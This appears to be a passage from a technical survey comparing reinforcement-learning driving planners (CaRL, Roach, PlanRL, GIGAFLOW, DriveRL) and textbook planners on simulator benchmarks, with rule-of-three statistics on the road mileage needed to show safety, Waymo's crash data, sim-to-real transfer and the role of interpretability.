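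Another approach is self-play, in which the same policy controls every vehicle in the simulation. The other drivers change and improve as training continues, so the policy cannot rely on them following one fixed rule such as IDM. Jaeger and colleagues describe GIGAFLOW, which trained this way in its own fast simulator and then scored 93.8 in nuPlan's reactive traffic. That result is stronger evidence against overfitting than CaRL's, because GIGAFLOW did not train in nuPlan. It needed a trillion steps, though Jaeger and colleagues count each vehicle's steps separately. Vehicles trained by self-play may learn to cooperate in ways people don't, such as leaving gaps that human drivers would not expect. One remedy is to reward the policy for movements that are likely under a model of human driving.

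### CaRL's reward

CaRL grew out of problems with Roach's reward, which adds up separate terms for speed, position and direction. CaRL's reward at each time step is

$$r_t = c_t \times \prod_i p_i - T$$

Here *c*<sub>t</sub> is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. The factors *p* are 1 when the car drives properly and lower when it speeds, gives an uncomfortable ride, strays from the lane centre or gets too close to a collision. For example, the speeding factor falls steadily from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. A car that completes 0.08% of its route in one step while driving 4 km/h too fast earns 0.04 instead of 0.08. Serious failures such as a collision end the drive, so the car earns nothing more. *T* is an extra deduction of 1 for collisions and running red lights.

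This reward gives the car no reason to wait at green lights, as some Roach policies did, because a stationary car gets no points and the whole route gives at most 100. In one example of this habit, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then accelerated to 5 m/s after passing it. This would hardly change a driving score. A planned trajectory covering one second would have shrunk from about 4 metres to 3, which would show the slowing but not that the reward was at fault.

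CaRL's simpler reward gives the policy less guidance, and it worked worse than Roach's when training used small batches. PPO adjusts the network after averaging over a batch of recorded steps. With batches of 256 steps, policies trained with CaRL's reward scored 21 in CARLA, and those trained with Roach's scored 34. With batches of 1,024, CaRL's reward led to a score of 38 and Roach's to a score of 2. The policies trained with Roach's reward got stuck at a poor solution in which the car did not drive at all on many routes, because a parked car keeps its good scores for position and direction. Large batches make it practical to collect data from many simulators at once, so CaRL could train for 300 million steps, 30 times as many as Roach.

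### Why CaRL beats Roach in one paper and loses in another

Jaeger and colleagues report that CaRL scored 42 points higher than Roach in CARLA, but Lim and colleagues, who developed PlanRL, report that Roach scored 17 points higher than CaRL on their main set of routes. The table compares the two experiments.

| | Jaeger and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA version | 0.9.15 | 0.9.10.1 |
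| Routes | 36, each with 5 to 21 staged dangerous situations | 76, based on Roach's original tests |
| Top speed of other traffic | 80 km/h | roughly 27 to 40 km/h |
| Roach's training | 10 million steps in CARLA 0.9.15 | up to 10 million steps in CARLA 0.9.10.1 |
| CaRL's training | 300 million steps in CARLA 0.9.15 | released version, trained with a different car and CARLA version |
| Roach's driving score | 22 | 75 |
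| CaRL's driving score | 64 | 58 |

Much of Roach's low score in the first experiment is due to the routes. Roach's reward favours a top speed of 6 m/s, and its input image shows only 8 metres behind the car. A vehicle coming up behind Roach at 80 km/h closes that distance in half a second. CaRL's image shows 50 metres behind and 78 metres ahead. According to Jaeger and colleagues, Roach's original tests also left out the staged dangerous situations, such as another car running a red light.

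The amount of training explains much of the rest. When both were trained for 10 million steps, CaRL's near-final design scored 31, while Roach scored 22 with its original training settings and 34 with settings that Jaeger and colleagues borrowed from research on Atari games. So CaRL had no clear lead with equal training, and 33 of its 64 points came with the increase to 300 million steps. This still supports the CaRL paper's main claim that the simple reward allows training on that scale, but it doesn't show that the reward is better for a team with a small budget.

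In the second experiment, CaRL drove an unfamiliar car in an older simulator, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a fully fair comparison. CaRL's main problems seem to have been getting stuck and hitting fixed objects. It hit other vehicles slightly less often than Roach, 0.27 times per kilometre against 0.31, but it got stuck 12 times as often. In a separate test with heavy traffic in Town 1, it hit fixed objects 0.45 times per kilometre against Roach's 0.05.

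One might expect this of a policy whose steering and throttle values suit a different car. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by running CaRL with its original car on the same routes. If it is right, direct control has a practical disadvantage, because CaRL cannot be adapted to a new car without retraining. A policy that outputs trajectories would need a new tracking controller, and it might also need some retraining if it had learned to compensate for the old one.

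The first experiment is good evidence that CaRL, with far more training, drives better than Roach in fast traffic with staged dangers. The second shows mainly that CaRL's released version drives poorly when the simulator is changed. The reversal therefore doesn't show which policy is better designed. The simulator change also makes PlanRL's 22-point lead over CaRL on the 76 routes weak evidence for planned trajectories. PlanRL's lead over Roach is stronger evidence, because Lim and colleagues trained both policies in the same setup.

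### Changing the planner and keeping the perception

Keeping the rest of the system fixed allows a more careful comparison of planners. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) did this with UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023. UniAD turns camera images into a list of detected road users, forecasts of their movements and a map of the drivable area. A learned planner then outputs six waypoints, half a second apart, and a controller follows them.

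Look wrote sixteen replacements for the learned planner by combining four ways of finding a path with four ways of turning it into a trajectory. The simplest path-finding method follows the road, and the other three search for a way round obstacles. One of these, hybrid A\*, considers only paths that a car could drive. The trajectory methods decide how fast to drive along the path and how far to depart from it. One samples smooth curves like PlanRL's, another optimises the controls of a bicycle model, a third chooses only the speed, and the fourth tries out simple arcs.

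All sixteen planners take UniAD's detections, forecasts and road map as input and return six waypoints to the same controller. This shared format made the swap possible. If UniAD had output steering values directly, each replacement would also have had to control the car, and a better score might have come from smoother steering rather than better planning. UniAD's readable perception output mattered just as much, because a textbook planner cannot use a list of unnamed features.

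Look tested the planners on three benchmarks:

- **nuScenes**, an open-loop test on recorded driving with UniAD's perception. The best textbook planner's average distance from the human's path was 0.735 metres, compared with 0.947 for UniAD's planner. It collided less often than UniAD's planner by a strict measure (0.14% against 0.53%) and more often by a coarse one (0.75% against 0.28%), mostly because the coarse measure misplaced a stationary car.
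- **nuPlan**, a closed-loop test with exact positions from the simulator. The same planner scored 90.0 in ordinary scenes with replayed traffic, compared with 92.8 for PDM-Closed. On Test14-hard with IDM traffic, it scored 79.3 and PDM-Closed scored 75.2.
- **HUGSIM**, a closed-loop test with realistic camera images. It reconstructs scenes from real drives and inserts extra cars, some of which steer at the tested car.

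HUGSIM provides the main result because the planners there had to rely on UniAD's perception. Its score multiplies the share of the route completed by an average score for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 over 436 scenarios. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher. The best, which combined hybrid A\* with optimisation, scored 41.8. The table shows its average scores by type of inserted car, with one standard error for each gain.

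| Inserted car | Gain | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Coming towards the tested car | 17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing its path | 15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Driving the same way | 10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| More than one type | 9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| No inserted car | 8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steering at the tested car | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

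The textbook planner treats most standing cars as obstacles and plans a path around them. For moving cars, it checks its trajectory against each car's forecast position at each moment. This check fails when a car steers toward the planner's own car, because UniAD's forecasts don't predict the turn. The textbook planner starts more slowly than UniAD's, but caution alone doesn't explain its lead, which was largest, at 14.6 points, in scenarios where the two planners drove at about the same speed.

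UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route, and Look concludes that the learned planner caused those crashes. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the cause could be either perception or planning. Look did not run the planners with the simulator's exact positions, which would have helped separate the two causes.

The 31 cases are good evidence that a better planner could have avoided the crash, but they don't prove that UniAD's perception was working properly. Once the two planners drive differently, their cameras record different scenes. The textbook planner might have approached a stationary car from an angle at which UniAD detected it more easily. A stricter test would restart each run a few seconds before the crash and swap the planner at that point. Even so, few experiments on end-to-end driving show this clearly whether perception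 or planning caused a crash.

The result also depends on HUGSIM's rules, which do not penalise driving in the oncoming lane and so make it easier to get round a standing car. nuPlan does penalise this, and there the planner that won on HUGSIM scored 81.6 in ordinary scenes, while the planner that follows the route scored 90.0. Look also replaced the planner of only one model, UniAD. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The experiment is strong evidence that UniAD's planner is worse than a good textbook one, but it does not show whether the best learned planners are also worse.

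### Exact positions and rare dangers

Roach, CaRL and PlanRL drive with privileged input, so their scores measure only how well they drive when perception is perfect. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, also tests planners with less accurate perception. Most papers on nuPlan, however, report only results with exact positions.

Some planners receive even more help. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, has the highest driving score in the CARLA tests by Jaeger and colleagues, 73 against CaRL's 64. But it reads from the simulator which type of dangerous situation is about to occur, which no perception system could give a real car, and applies special rules for that type.

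In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recorded driving, a policy can also get help from the recording. The intended routes are not public, so researchers often give the policy part of the path the human driver took. Jaeger and colleagues point out that this can reveal which lane the human chose, or even exactly how to steer.

Recorded driving also contains few dangerous moments, so a policy that learns from it gets little practice with them. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) studied this with offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy trains only on recordings, here from over 100,000 Waymo scenes. When training sampled every moment equally often, the policy crashed in 16.0% of 1,000 test scenes, or 14.0% if training also rewarded imitation of the human driver.

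Guillen-Perez then showed policies difficult moments more often during training. The most successful method used five simpler networks, each trained on a different part of the data, and treated a moment as difficult if their outputs differed. It reduced the collision rate to 5.5%, or about 55 of the 1,000 scenes. Choosing moments when the human did something unusual reduced the rate to 6.5%, and using hand-written signs of danger, such as two vehicles on converging paths, reduced it to 8.0%. These are large improvements, but the best policy also received five points from the human's future path, so the test has the weakness that Jaeger and colleagues describe.

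The same scarcity affects testing. A benchmark made of ordinary recordings contains too few dangerous moments to show how a policy handles them, so CARLA and HUGSIM stage them. They can stage only the dangers their designers thought of. CaRL's test routes contain seven types of danger, and CaRL trained on the same seven in the same towns. Its score of 64 is evidence of how it handles those seven, but little evidence of how it would react to others, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

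## How much evidence a claim of road safety needs

A developer who distrusts simulators and wants to prove a car safe on real roads would have to drive it hundreds of millions of miles if safety is measured by deaths.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has a true death rate of λ per mile and drives *n* miles. If deaths happen independently and the rate stays constant, the probability that nobody dies is

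$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, a fleet that has driven a million miles without a death could still have a rate as high as three deaths per million miles, about 270 times the human rate.

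According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), 1.10 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2025. To bring the upper bound down to that rate, a fleet must drive 3/(1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 273 million miles without a death. The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles, though first-quarter rates are usually low.

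A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing this test. One twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe a 74% chance. A single death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this argument about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Using a slightly older death rate, they calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the necessary 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need about 400 years to drive. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone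 could not demonstrate safety before launch. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that a fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks, but by then the cars would already be in widespread use.

The EU's indicative target of one death per ten million hours is stricter. By the same rule, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets this target, or 750 million miles at 25 mph.

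The calculation also assumes that the death rate stays constant, but a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet completes its 273 million miles without a death, then installs a retrained network that is five times as dangerous as a human driver. The new version has a 58% chance of driving its first ten million miles without a death, so the combined record would probably still show none. Strictly, the old miles are evidence only about the old version, and to count them towards the new one, the developer needs a separate reason to think that the update did not make the driving more dangerous.

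### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human crash rate is known exactly.

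| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (%) | 95% confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 | 85–99 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 | 77–85 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 | 79–85 |

The expected numbers come from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary by area. It also raises the expected number of injury crashes for human drivers, since NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The comparison includes every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with a Waymo car in traffic, regardless of fault.

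The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo compiled these results itself, but it used crash reports it must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

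The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report classifies it that way, and marks the severity as unknown until it has the report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its mileage is close to the 273 million miles given by the rule of three, but that figure uses a national death rate that includes motorways and country roads. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The five cities also get little snow.

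The totals combine every software version Waymo has used. Waymo argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to compare. It evaluates each new version separately before release. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of Waymo's crashes over 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the current 82%. Updates therefore don't seem to have made the fleet much more dangerous overall, but a bad version that drove only a few million miles would barely affect the totals.

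Waymo's safety data measure the whole service, including the sensors and the remote staff who give the car information in unusual situations. The data do not include how the company trains its driving policy or what the policy outputs, so this record is not evidence for reinforcement learning in particular.

### From simulation to the road

A policy that learned in a simulator has to work on a real car before it can collect any of these miles. Hu and colleagues explain that a policy can drive perfectly in simulation and fail on the road because of small differences in sensor noise, in the vehicle's response or in other people's behaviour. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) adds that most such policies depend on their simulator for input and output. Roach, for example, needs privileged input, and its commands suit the simulated car. Jaeger and colleagues did not transfer CaRL to a real car.

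Researchers have made some progress on each difference. For the vehicle's response, *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes running a policy on a real vehicle, without further training, by keeping that vehicle aligned with a virtual one, and the two stayed close together. According to the paper, the method should cope with changes in tyres, road friction and weather, but higher speeds are left to future work.

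*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a privileged policy to teach a student planner that drives from camera images. The student learned in traffic where it controlled many of the vehicles itself. On HUGSIM's realistic images, it scored 14.6 points more than a student trained by simple imitation. HUGSIM is still a simulator, so this result covers only part of the step to a real car.

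The behaviour of other road users is harder to reproduce. GIGAFLOW's policy learned to deal with them by self-play. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. The finished policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, which *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives as 3 million km.

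The training distance is almost four times what the rule of three requires, but it doesn't count towards a safety claim, because the policy was still changing. The 17.5 years are better evidence, but only of how often incidents happen in GIGAFLOW's own simulator. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW trained entirely on synthetic maps, with road users that all had the same dynamics.

*SPACeR* (2025) also warns that self-play policies may not coordinate safely with people, and *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* found signs of this problem. Its policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use them on real roads. In tests on other simulators, the policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also ignored stop signs and exploited the reward at traffic lights.

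The carmaker Xiaomi's technical report *DriveZero* (2026) describes DriveRL, a policy that scored 95.2 on nuPlan in replayed traffic and 94.3 in IDM traffic, ahead of CaRL's best version in both. Xiaomi also drove a version of the policy in real traffic on a small fleet. It trained that version by self-play because replayed and rule-based traffic does not respond as real drivers do. The truck developer PlusAI also describes training its autonomous trucks by self-play in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

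DriveRL outputs jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and the rate at which the steering angle changes. These are even harder to read than Roach's outputs because a person would need to know the car's current acceleration and steering angle to interpret them. Xiaomi's team also ran DriveRL forward to produce trajectories, then used these to train a planner that drives from camera images. That planner proposes 64 trajectories and scores each for qualities such as progress and collision avoidance, so its output is readable, unlike DriveRL's.

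A small fleet can show whether a policy copes with real sensors and real drivers, but it cannot drive far enough to establish a death rate. Simulation can cheaply reject a dangerous planner. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planner from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated drives with exact information about the scene. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as a human driver. Even if its true crash rate were a tenth of that, it would still be about 200 times the human rate. Showing that a planner is slightly safer than human drivers would require much more accurate simulated traffic.

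### What interpretability could save

Being able to read a policy might let a developer rely less on mileage, by helping engineers find faults, limit retesting after an update and choose better tests. It does not reduce the 273 million miles, because that number depends only on the human death rate.

Hu and colleagues assert that opacity makes it extremely hard to debug a learned planner or formally verify its safety. CW-Net's road tests provide some evidence, because the display revealed, without a crash, a phantom vehicle and a planner that was not responding to a cyclist. The tests show that readable concepts can expose faults, but not how many test miles the concepts save. People also find faults by watching a car drive, as they did with Roach at green lights. A direct test would plant the same faults in a policy, give readable concepts to only half of the engineers, and compare how many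 miles of driving each group needed to find the faults.

The case for limiting retesting is stronger, at least for decision trees. If an engineer changes only the formula in one leaf, the old and new versions behave identically on any drive that never reaches that leaf, so the old record of those drives still counts. If drives that reach the leaf account for 1% of all miles, the developer needs about 2.7 million new miles of such drives without a death, instead of 273 million miles of every kind. This follows from how a tree works and needs no experimental support.

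The saving in miles holds only if perception and the surrounding traffic stay the same and engineers can seek out or stage the relevant drives, since waiting for them to occur would take as many miles as before. Retraining the whole tree would also remove the saving, because any leaf could change.

Retraining a large network can change its output in every situation, so engineers cannot identify drives that the update did not affect. They can run old recordings through both versions and compare the outputs. Readable outputs help, because a change from "wait" to "change lane left" is easier to notice than a small change in a steering value. But the comparison covers only situations in the recordings.

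A readable rule could also help engineers choose tests. If a tree brakes when the gap to the car ahead is under 12 metres, they can test gaps of 11 and 13 metres instead of picking distances at random. This could plausibly reduce the number of tests needed, but the saving has not been measured. Other methods can also find difficult situations without reading the policy. Guillen-Perez, for example, found them by looking for moments when several networks disagreed. Researchers would have to show that tests chosen by reading the policy reveal more faults than the same number chosen by such methods.

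Unfaithful explanations could make testing worse. Engineers who believed a car was stopping for red lights, when it was responding to cross traffic, might never test it at a red light with no cross traffic.
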